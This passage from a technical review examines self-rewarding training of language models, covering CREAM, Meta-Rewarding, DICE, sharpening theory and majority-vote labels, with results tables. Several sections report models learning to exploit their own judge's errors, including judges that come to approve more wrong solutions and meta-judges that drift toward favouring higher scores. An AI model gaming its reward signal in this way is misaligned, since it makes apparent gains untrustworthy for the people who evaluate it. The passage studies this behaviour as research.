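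On Llama 3 the differences are much smaller, perhaps because the model already answered 80% of the questions correctly. CREAM, which still uses the model's own reward, finished 1.25 points above the run with external labels, which was meant to be an upper bound. Nearly all of that lead comes from GSM8K, where the external run fell from 80.8% to 76.0% in its second round. On the other four tests, the final averages were nearly equal, at 83.8% for CREAM and 83.6% for the external run.

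### CREAM's consistency weighting

CREAM keeps the model's own labels but relies on them less when the model's rankings have changed since the previous round. At the start of a round, the current model and the previous one each rank the five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. With five answers there are ten pairs, so if the two models order nine of them the same way, that prompt's rate is 0.9.

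The method then selects the best and worst answers in the usual way and trains on the pair in both directions, with weight $C$ on the model's own label and weight $1-C$ on the reversed label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -C \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = C$, which means $\Delta = \log\frac{C}{1-C}$. If $C$ is 0.9, training stops increasing $\Delta$ once it reaches about 2.2. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $C = 1$ and keeps increasing $\Delta$ without limit, even if the label is wrong or the two answers are equally good.

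Most of the gain seems to come from making training less confident in general, rather than from finding the unreliable pairs and learning less from them. When Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own consistency rate, Llama 3 finished at 82.24%, lower than the 83.37% it reached with one average rate for all prompts. They attribute this to noise, because each prompt's rate rests on only five answers. Reducing the weight of the ordinary DPO loss to a quarter, which makes the updates smaller but does not add a stopping point, helped less, with a final score of 81.32%.

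The first round with Llama 3 is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report an average consistency rate of 0.39, which would put 61% of the weight on the reversed labels. The model would then have trained slightly against its own ranking, but its average accuracy rose by 1.5 points, twice as much as in the standard loop. A rate below one half is not very surprising, because the first round has no earlier DPO model and the comparison ranking uses the original model's log-probability instead. The current ranking subtracts that same quantity, which tends to push the two rankings in opposite directions. However, another table in the paper gives a rate of 0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison, at which the model would have followed its own labels. If 0.39 is right, the first round's gain can't be due to the information in the model's ranking.

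Wang and colleagues also used the external reward to calculate the consistency rate, while the model still supplied the labels. After one round, this raised Llama 2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% and left Llama 3's almost unchanged. When the external reward supplied the labels, Llama 2 had reached 58.9%. A rough estimate of the labels' reliability thus helped Llama 2 much less than better labels did.

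### Later rounds and prompted judging

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues continue the Llama 3 runs for three more rounds. With the plain implicit reward, average accuracy fell from 80.7% after the second round to 79.3%, 75.6% and then 68.6% after the fifth, well below the starting model's 80.2%. CREAM peaked at 83.7% after the third round and was still at 82.7% after the fifth. Two rounds were therefore too few to show how badly the standard loop would do, even on the stronger model. They did not extend the external run, so they could not check whether good labels would also have stopped helping.

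The larger Llama 2 13B also got worse. Two rounds with the plain implicit reward lowered its average from 55.4% to 49.3% and its GSM8K score from 36.1% to 20.8%, while CREAM raised the average to 57.5%. A weak start did not always lead to decline. A version of Llama 3 8B without chat tuning averaged only 34.5% after fine-tuning, but rose slightly to 35.6% in the standard loop and reached 42.7% with CREAM.

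Fu and colleagues proved that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds. But their theorem concerns self-consistency rather than correctness, so it does little to rule out declines like these.

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues also repeated the Llama 3 experiment with a judging prompt in place of the implicit reward. This run comes closest to testing a self-judge.

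| Labels for Llama 3 8B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | 80.24% | 77.62% | 77.17% |
| Self-judge with consistency weighting | 80.24% | 80.18% | 80.59% |
| Implicit reward | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| External reward and correct answers | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

The plain self-judge made the model worse, lowering its OpenBookQA score by 6.2 points, although its GSM8K score rose slightly. Consistency weighting mostly just prevented the damage. The seed data that Wang and colleagues describe contain no judging examples. Such examples greatly improved the judge in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, so a better-prepared self-judge might have done less harm. On Mistral 7B, though, judging examples had not been enough to lift the judge above chance.

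### How accurate the self-judge has to be

Small models don't always need an external judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended questions in medicine, science and research, with either the model itself or a larger model as judge. The self-judged model did nearly as well as those trained with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters. *Grad2Reward* did not use DPO on preference pairs, so the result may not carry over to the standard loop. It does suggest that size alone is a poor predictor of whether a model's judgments will be useful.

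Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested each model's judging on its own answers, which avoids the main weakness of RewardBench. They trained models to answer safety-related questions and had GPT-5 assess both the answers and the self-judge's verdicts. As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B initially agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers. Over three rounds of the standard loop, the average score GPT-5 gave its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. Llama 3.2 3B started with 71.8% agreement, and its average score fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. With CREAM, the 3B model's score still fell, but only to 56.4%.

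The two models differ in more than their judging, so Zhu and colleagues also varied label accuracy for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, by flipping some of its correct verdicts at random.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no flips) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

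A fairly small loss of accuracy turned improvement into decline. For Llama 3.2 3B, Zhu and colleagues instead corrected some of the wrong verdicts. At about 75% to 77% agreement, answer quality stopped improving and sometimes fell, while at about 80% it rose for a round or two and then levelled off. Less accurate labels therefore seem to explain much of the smaller model's collapse.

These thresholds don't apply directly to pairwise accuracy, because the judge in this experiment labels each answer either safe or unsafe. GPT-5 judged nearly 90% of the starting models' answers safe, so a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with it that often without producing any preference pairs. An agreement rate of 72% may therefore reflect a much worse judge than a pairwise accuracy of 72% would. Zhu and colleagues expect the threshold to depend on the model and the task.

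They also ran the loop with a frozen self-judge, and the results help explain why most of the damage from poor labels often comes after the first round. At 72.1% initial agreement, answer quality fell by only about half a point in the first round. Over the next two rounds, it fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing with the model, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed frozen. Training on bad labels had evidently made the judge worse, which made its next labels worse still. The same process could explain why Llama 2 7B lost 1.4 points in its first round with the implicit reward and 7.9 in its second, although Wang and colleagues did not test this with a frozen version.

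With the unaltered labels, Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.6 points of answer quality with the frozen self-judge and 2.3 with the updated one, so about 70% of the gain did not require the judge to improve. The 0.7-point difference is between single runs and could be noise.

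## Training the judge as well as the policy

If the updated self-judge's small advantage in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is real, it depends on the judge improving along with the model, which a fixed labeller cannot do. The original loop did not train judging directly, and the Llama 2 70B judge's accuracy rose by only three points over its two rounds. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Tianhao Wu and colleagues added a step that trains the judging. They suspected that if the judge does not improve, the gains run out quickly or the model learns to exploit the judge's errors.

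### How the model compares its own judgments

They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times on the five-point scheme. The average score decided which answers formed a preference pair, as in the standard loop. The new part builds pairs of judgments:

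1. For each prompt, the method takes the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it.
2. The model reads two judgments of that answer, along with the marking scheme, and names the more accurate one. In this role it is a "meta-judge". Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the model sees each pair in both orders.
3. A win counts for less in the position that the meta-judge favours. If 60% of wins go to the judgment shown first, a win in first place counts 0.4 and a win in second place 0.6.
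4. Each judgment $m$ receives a rating $\varepsilon_m$, fitted so that $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$ matches how often $m$ beats $n$. This is the Bradley-Terry model again. The judgment with the highest rating becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest rating the rejected one.

DPO then trains the model on the answer pairs and the judgment pairs together.

A second addition controls answer length. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, and $\rho$ a number between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest of those scoring at least $S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$, which all count as equally good. The rejected answer is the longest of those scoring at most $S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$. For example, if scores range from 3.6 to 4.6 and $\rho = 0.3$, the shortest answer scoring at least 4.3 is paired with the longest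 scoring at most 3.9. Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the usual rule of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, whereas their length had more than doubled in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### Gains with and without judge training

For comparison, Tianhao Wu and colleagues ran plain self-rewarding from the same starting point, with length control but no judgment pairs. The last two measures in the table evaluate the judge. One is its agreement with human rankings of human-written answers. For the other, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the two. The table marks where ties are included or excluded.

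| Measure | Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Plain | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| | Judge training | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| Judge's agreement with humans, ties included | Plain | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| | Judge training | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
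| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, ties excluded | Plain | 73.5% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 72.7% | 78.4% |
| | Judge training | 73.5% | 68.8% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 79.3% |

Training the judge as well as the policy finished 3.95 points ahead of plain self-rewarding on AlpacaEval. The choice of prompts gives each final score a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so the lead is only suggestive. On Arena-Hard, judge training finished at 29.1 and plain self-rewarding at 27.3, each with a 95% interval of about two points either way. Plain self-rewarding had been slightly ahead there after round 3.

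Only the first two rounds included judgment pairs, but the lead grew most in round 4, when neither model was trained to judge. It was 2.3 points after round 2, 0.6 after round 3, and almost 4 after round 4. A better judge could have a delayed effect, since each round's labels come from the previous round's model, but chance could produce the same pattern.

The two runs also differed in length control and checkpoint choice. In rounds 2 and 3, $\rho$ was 0.32 with judge training and 0 in the plain run, and in round 4 it was 0.4 and 0.1. Repeating the plain run's last round with $\rho = 0.3$ gave 35.83%, so stricter length control in that round alone doesn't explain the gap. The earlier rounds weren't repeated with a higher $\rho$. In round 2, the judge-training run used a checkpoint from the fourth pass over the data, while the plain run used one from the first.

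Training a model to judge might also improve its answers directly, without any change in the labels. The initial fine-tuning, on judging examples alone, raised the Arena-Hard score from 20.6 to 24.2. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen2.5 32B base model trained on about four parts judging data to one part ordinary data did about as well on chat benchmarks as its developer's chat-tuned version. To separate this direct effect from any effect of better labels, one could have the judge-trained model label answers for a second model that is never trained on the judgment pairs.

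### Win rates rose without a better judge

In the plain run, the judge's agreement with humans was 63.0% after the first round and 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5% after the next three. Over the same rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose by 8.6 points. The policy evidently kept improving even though the judge did not improve by this measure.

The judgments can still be useful. Agreement of 60% is better than chance, and picking the best and worst of seven answers is easier than ranking two chosen at random. A better judge might still have helped. The test covers 580 answers to 190 prompts, so each figure has an error of roughly two points and the small decline may not be real. Like Yuan and colleagues' test, it uses human-written answers.

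Agreement with GPT-4's comparisons is closer to what the loop requires. In the plain run, it dropped from 73.5% to about 60% for two rounds and then recovered to 78.4%. Judge training made the drop much smaller, but by round 4 the two judges' agreement was almost equal. By this measure, a frozen copy of the starting judge would have labelled better in rounds 2 and 3 than the updated judge did. The test favours the starting judge somewhat, because the answers came from the original Llama model and not from the later versions. The plain run still gained 3.5 and 4.5 points in those two rounds, despite the lower agreement.

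If better judging drove the gains, the run with the more accurate labeller should usually have gained more. The next table lists each round's gain alongside the agreement of the model that labelled its pairs.

| Round | Labeller's agreement with humans, plain | Labeller's agreement with humans, judge training | Win-rate gain, plain | Win-rate gain, judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.0% | 57.7% | +3.5 | +4.8 |
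| 3 | 64.1% | 66.6% | +4.5 | +2.8 |
| 4 | 60.2% | 63.4% | +0.6 | +4.0 |

Higher labeller accuracy coincided with the larger gain only in round 4. Three rounds of noisy figures can't rule out a link between accuracy and gain, but they provide little evidence for one.

Judge training also quickly became less useful. At first the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons. After one round it did so in 98%, so the second round of judge training largely rewarded giving higher scores. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which leaves less room to tell good answers apart. When two judgments gave the same score, the rate at which the meta-judge chose the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Tianhao Wu and colleagues name these biases among the main limitations of the method.

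### Two comparisons with external reward models

In one of the paper's ablation runs, an external judge chose the answer pairs for the first round. The judge was Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of the policy. The resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 24.63%, slightly below the starting model's, compared with 27.85% for Meta-Rewarding and 26.93% for plain self-rewarding. Tianhao Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling favours long answers.

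This result favors the self-judge, but the evidence is limited. The run lasted one round, in which the self-judged models themselves gained only 1.5 to 2.4 points, and a different reward model might have done much better. On the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, both AutoJ judges were ahead of the self-judge after one round.

The paper also cites a score of 38.77% for SPPO (self-play preference optimization), an iterative method that starts from the same Llama model but takes its labels from an external reward model trained on many human and GPT-4 preferences. That is 0.7 points below Meta-Rewarding and 3.3 above plain self-rewarding. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the judge, because SPPO also uses its own loss in place of DPO, and its developers chose their own prompts, pairs and settings. Changing just one such choice, the source of the rejected answers, made a 5.8-point difference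 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The score does show that a loop with an external labeller can bring this model to about the same level as self-judging does.

### Runs with a frozen self-judge

The clearest comparison of a frozen and an updated self-judge uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a physician-written checklist for each question. The model wrote four answers to each question, a grader decided which checklist items each answer met, and the answer's reward was the share of available points it earned. The grader was either a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B or the current version of the model being trained.

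| Grader during training | Score on 1,000 harder questions, graded by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.147 |
| Frozen copy | 0.446 |
| Current model, grading temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Current model, grading temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |

The frozen grader produced 85% to 88% of the gain. Updating the grader increased the gain in every run, but better grading may not be the reason. Ye and colleagues measured the model's agreement with physicians at 0.670 before training and 0.675 after training with the frozen grader. In the self-graded run, this score tracked answer length, and answers reached the maximum length sooner than with the frozen grader. Longer answers can meet more checklist items, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less clear and concise. The checklists also put much of the physicians' knowledge into the reward, so grading was easier than it would be for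 a judge that must decide for itself what a good answer contains.

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, made the same comparison with DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, sampling new answers throughout training. Their judge describes what an answer lacks, and the rating is the answer's similarity to that description, which a separate text-embedding model measures. Against the untrained model, the version with the frozen judge won 52.0% of comparisons, the version with the updated judge 51.3%, and a version with random ratings 49.9%. With 1,000 test answers, the standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points, so none of these results differs clearly from the others or from the 50% expected with no effect. The DPO loss, which starts at 0.69, fell by less than 0.01 in every run. The models had hardly changed, so the experiment can't show which judge is better.

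None of these experiments isolates the value of an improving self-judge in the standard loop. That would require several rounds of DPO on general instructions, comparing a frozen self-judge with an updated one over several runs of each. Zhu and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it covers safety questions and uses a single run for each condition.

### Whether judging and answering improve together

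Mathematics is a good test of the virtuous circle because the answers are easy to check. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025), Qwen2.5-Math models wrote six candidates for each step of a solution, compared them in pairs, and were trained with DPO on the best and worst candidates.

| Model | Average on six mathematics tests, before and after three rounds | Judge's accuracy on 500 pairs of steps, before and after |
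|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.3%, 55.7% | 92.8%, 92.2% |
| 72B | 55.9%, 60.6% | 95.6%, 95.6% |

Both models improved by more than four points with no measurable change in their judging. The judges were already very accurate, thanks to about 4,000 examples written by OpenAI's o1 model and checked against a separate reward model. It seems to have been enough for the judges to stay accurate without improving.

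Other evidence on the link is mixed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judge other models' answers more accurately on questions they answer correctly themselves. Learning to answer more questions might therefore improve judging, although some questions may just be easier both to answer and to judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two model families through the stages of post-training. The stories the models wrote became more predictable, but their preference for predictable writing when judging barely changed.

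Training can make the judge's approval less informative. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma 3 12B both solved school mathematics problems and judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In three of five runs, the share of solutions the judge approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share that were correct did not change significantly. In those three runs, the judge went from approving 54% of wrong solutions to approving 75% to 82% of them.

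### What an updated judge can offer

There is still a good argument for updating the judge. With a fixed judge, the model can learn only the distinctions that judge can make, and once all the model's answers meet its criteria, its labels add little information. An updated judge may still be able to distinguish between the model's current answers. Using one model for both roles also saves computation. Ye and colleagues cut the time per training step by up to 30% by doing without a separate grader.

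The best evidence that a frozen judge limits gains comes from *J-Zero*, which trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning for ten rounds. The judge was an external reward model, either frozen or retrained every round. The two versions performed similarly for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge levelled off. It ended with 82% of the retrained version's gain on tests with checkable answers and 60% on open-ended ones. Most self-rewarding experiments stop after two to four rounds, which may be too early to see this limit.

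The retrained judge in *J-Zero*, however, learned from pairs ranked by how the answers were produced, not by its own verdicts. For example, an answer assembled from solved sub-problems ranked above one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside check, agreed with that rule on only 21% of pairs in the first round, but on 70% to 80% later. The result supports updating the judge with new information, but does not show that a judge can improve by itself.

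*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gave the judge outside information. It trained one model to answer questions and to rank answers from existing preference data, and let the model score its own answers during reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model reached 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with a separate, frozen reward model built from the same preference data. It also led with two other base models. The policy was again trained to judge, so its lead may not come entirely from better labels. The model scored about 85% on RewardBench with the preference data, but only 62.4% without it. The best judges were also not the best at answering. A version trained without open-ended instructions scored 85.2% on RewardBench but only 31.43 on AlpacaEval, ten points below the untrained model.

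Improving the judge alone can improve the policy. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge by reinforcement learning, then used DPO to train Qwen3.6-27B on preference pairs labeled by either that judge or its untrained version. The model trained on the trained judge's labels scored 1.6 to 2.4 points higher on all three tests.

The judge's training relied on self-assessment. One copy of the model checked whether answers met a list of criteria, and a second copy scored the first one's reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on a set of hard criteria rose from 60.8% to 73.7% when the second copy was updated at every step, but only to 62.7% when it was frozen. Replacing the second copy with a larger external model gave 73.1%. On two of three other tests, training with the frozen copy worked about as well as training with the updated one at its best.

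These gains did not last if training continued. Liu and colleagues found the best stopping point at about step 130 of 200. By the end, accuracy on the hard criteria had risen further, to 75.9%, but accuracy on the full set of criteria had fallen from 95.3% to 89.7%, below the untrained judge's 92.1%. They needed 100 prompts with human-checked labels to know when to stop.

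## Self-generated signals that involve no judging

In Tianhao Wu and colleagues' plain self-rewarding run, win rates rose although the self-judge's agreement with humans did not. But the self-judge still supplied every label, so a loop with no judge is a harder test of the claim that gains come from self-judging. Such loops take their labels from something the model produces anyway. Researchers have tried the implicit reward, the answer's log-probability, and the number of sampled answers that agree.

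### How each signal labels the same answers

Suppose a model writes five answers to "What is 15% of 240?", for which the correct result is 36. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Result | Log-probability, current model | Log-probability, reference model | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | Answers with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one line | 36 | −12 | −13 | 0.1 | 3 |
| B, with steps | 36 | −40 | −48 | 0.8 | 3 |
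| C, with steps | 36 | −35 | −39 | 0.4 | 3 |
| D, one line | 24 | −8 | −7 | −0.1 | 1 |
| E, with steps | 3.6 | −44 | −41 | −0.3 | 1 |

The implicit reward chooses B and rejects E, because earlier training raised B's probability the most and lowered E's the most. The log-probability also rejects E, but it chooses D, a wrong answer. Every token lowers an answer's log-probability, so this signal favours short answers. Agreement chooses A, B or C at random and rejects D or E. It needs a result that a program can extract and compare, whereas the other two work for any text.

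### Implicit rewards and the length correction

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DICE. The experiments started from Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each of two rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and DICE selected the best and worst by their implicit reward.

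In the first Zephyr round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward,

$$\hat r(y) - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. They searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length gap closest to zero. A value of 0.023 cut it to 21 characters. They also mixed some of the original UltraFeedback pairs back in, so that the model would not forget its earlier training.

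| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Zephyr, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on UltraFeedback, reference model updated | 12.69% | 13.40% | 4.58% | 18.20% | 22.29% | 22.50% |
| Self-judge | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% |
| DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% |

DICE gained 8.0 points on Zephyr, several times the self-judge's gain, and 9.4 on Llama 3, more than twice the self-judge's gain. But the runs differed in more than the labeller. The self-judge had no training on judging examples, and its run, as described, used neither the length penalty nor the replayed pairs. Without the penalty and the replayed pairs, Zephyr reached only 13.32% in the first round with the implicit reward, below the self-judge. Adding the length penalty alone raised this to 18.88%. Most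 of DICE's lead may therefore come from the penalty, and a self-judge with the same correction might have done as well.

The implicit reward contained useful information. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preference pairs. But that information came from GPT-4, which had labelled UltraFeedback. DPO stored those preferences in the model's probabilities, and DICE applied them to new answers. Where the implicit reward reflected only supervised fine-tuning, as in the first round on Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell.

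Chen and colleagues suspect that fresh samples were one of the main sources of their gain, as the iteration explanation would predict. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own log-probabilities adds no new information, so it is less obvious why the model should improve. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation called sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on the answers that the model already scores highest.

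This can change the output because a model may rarely produce its own most likely answer. Suppose 60% of answers begin with "First" and split evenly among five continuations, so each has a probability of 12%. The other 40% begin with "Let", and one of those answers has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely word at each step selects "First" and then a 12% answer. Finding the most likely complete answer is computationally intractable in the worst case, but comparing the probabilities of many samples is easy. Training can store the result of that comparison in the model, so that it later needs only one sample.

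The formula for the best model under the DPO objective shows the effect. With the reward $r(y) = \log q(y)$, it becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto q(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 11, so an answer that starts out 1.5 times as probable as another ends up about 86 times as probable. The formula contains no measure of quality, so sharpening helps only if the more probable answers tend to be better. The theory assumes this, and its question is how many samples the process needs.

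Let $y^*(x)$ be the starting model's most likely answer to prompt $x$, and let

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{q(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the top answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $C$ is 100. Huang and colleagues consider every method that can only sample answers and read off their probabilities. To give the top answer more than half the probability on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, any such method needs, in the worst case, at least about

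$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. A model that spreads its probability thinly is therefore expensive to sharpen. Supervised fine-tuning on the most likely of many samples comes within logarithmic factors of this limit, provided the model can represent the distribution of those selected answers.

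The guarantee for a DPO-like method needs more assumptions. The top answer must be at least $1+\gamma$ times as probable as any other, and the required number of samples grows with $1/\gamma^2$. The loss also fits the size of the difference in log-probability between two answers, whereas ordinary DPO uses only which answer has the higher log-probability.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 answers to each question. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 19% relative to the original model when it picked the most likely word at each step, but accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 2%. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers the self-judge scored highest had done little for Llama 2 70B or Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing from 50 answers may be more selective than self-judging was, and mathematics is a different kind of test.

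When Huang and colleagues used log-probability to select answers, without training, it failed in two situations. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to indicate correctness. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, log-probability favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning. Choosing the most common final answer generally worked better.

### The guarantee for repeated rounds

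Fu and colleagues extended the analysis from one round to $T$ rounds, again with log-probability as the reward. They first proved that after a single round, in the worst case, the new model gives its top answer a probability of one half or less on at least a fraction of about $\sqrt{C_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$ of prompts, where $C_0$ is the starting model's $C$ and $n$ is the number of answer pairs. If $n$ is only about as large as $C_0\log|\Pi|$, one round of any algorithm can fail on a substantial share of prompts.

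Their main result bounds the failure rate after $T$ rounds. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\Pr_x\big[p_T(y_T^*\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{C_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

Here $p_T$ is the final model and $y_T^*$ is its most likely answer. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model, at any stage including the start, assigns to its top answer on any prompt. The constant $\gamma$ is now the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up at any stage. The proof assumes that both constants are positive, that the model can represent the optimum it is trained toward, and that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

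The second term in the brackets depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $c = 0.01$, $C_0 = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the expression in brackets equals 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two and 10.6 after three, and it never falls below 10.

This is a smaller benefit than "overcoming poor initialization" suggests. Because $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, $C_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is then never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound as stated. Fu and colleagues also derive the number of rounds that makes the starting model's influence negligible, roughly $\log(cC_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$. Since $cC_0$ is at most 1, this number is never positive, so by this formula a second round is never needed. A weak start also makes $c$ small, and the term with $c$ remains however many rounds are run.

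More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover prompted judging, because a self-judge's score need not track the answer's log-probability. A competent judge would mark answer D in the example down for its wrong result, even though D has the highest log-probability. Fu and colleagues point out that gains in self-rewarding experiments come early and then level off, which is consistent with their bound. But other causes could produce the same pattern, such as answers growing too similar to teach the model much. Huang and colleagues note that a judge's score would fit their general definition of sharpening, but they did not test one, and their guarantees assume log-probability.

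### Agreement among sampled answers

Voting has the strongest results on problems with a definite answer. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem and counted how many reached each result. The chosen solution has the most common result and the rejected one the least common. They kept a problem only if at least half of the solutions agreed, a threshold they raised in the second round. Each pair's loss has the weight

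$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k},$$

where $V$ is the number of votes for a solution's result and $k$ the number of solutions. In the earlier example, the weight would be (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. The idea is that mistakes tend to scatter, while correct solutions meet at the same result.

| Training of Llama 3 8B (base model) | GSM8K, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | MATH, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
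| DPO, labels from votes | 41.2% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| DPO, labels from correct answers | 41.2% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| DPO, labels from an external reward model | 41.2% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 14.5% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on majority solutions | 41.2% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 16.8% | 17.0% |

Training with votes achieved 98% of the gain from training with correct answers on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. Votes also beat the external reward model, ArmoRM, even though its training data included data from both benchmarks. Prasad and colleagues found that ArmoRM ranked a wrong solution above a correct one more often than the votes did. Votes produced more ties, but these do no harm because they have zero weight.

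The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the voting run also used model-written problems. The weights made little difference by the end, as training without them still reached 62.6% on GSM8K. Because the starting model had no instruction tuning, some of the gain in every row may come from learning to lay out a solution properly.

Accurate labels still mattered. On MATH, Prasad and colleagues varied the share of votes a result needed. With a threshold of 10%, chosen solutions were correct 18 percentage points more often than rejected ones, and one round of training brought accuracy to 15.4%. With a threshold of 50%, the difference was 57 points and accuracy reached 17.4%, even with about a quarter as many pairs. At 70%, the labels were even more accurate, but fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

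*TTRL* (2025) uses majority votes to set the reward for reinforcement learning on the test questions, without their correct answers. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The trained model can become more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, and its accuracy comes close to that of a model trained on the correct answers.

### When the most common answer is wrong

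Voting can go wrong in two ways, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate mathematically. Suppose a question has two possible results and the model gives the correct one with probability $\rho$. The majority among $m$ samples may differ from the result that the model gives most often overall. The chance of this is at most

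$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2},$$

so more samples soon remove the problem. But if $\rho$ is below one half, the overall favourite is itself wrong. With 33 samples and $\rho = 0.7$, the label is wrong at most 7% of the time. With $\rho = 0.3$ it is wrong at least 93% of the time, and further samples only make the wrong label more certain. Without outside information, the model's votes on these two questions look the same.

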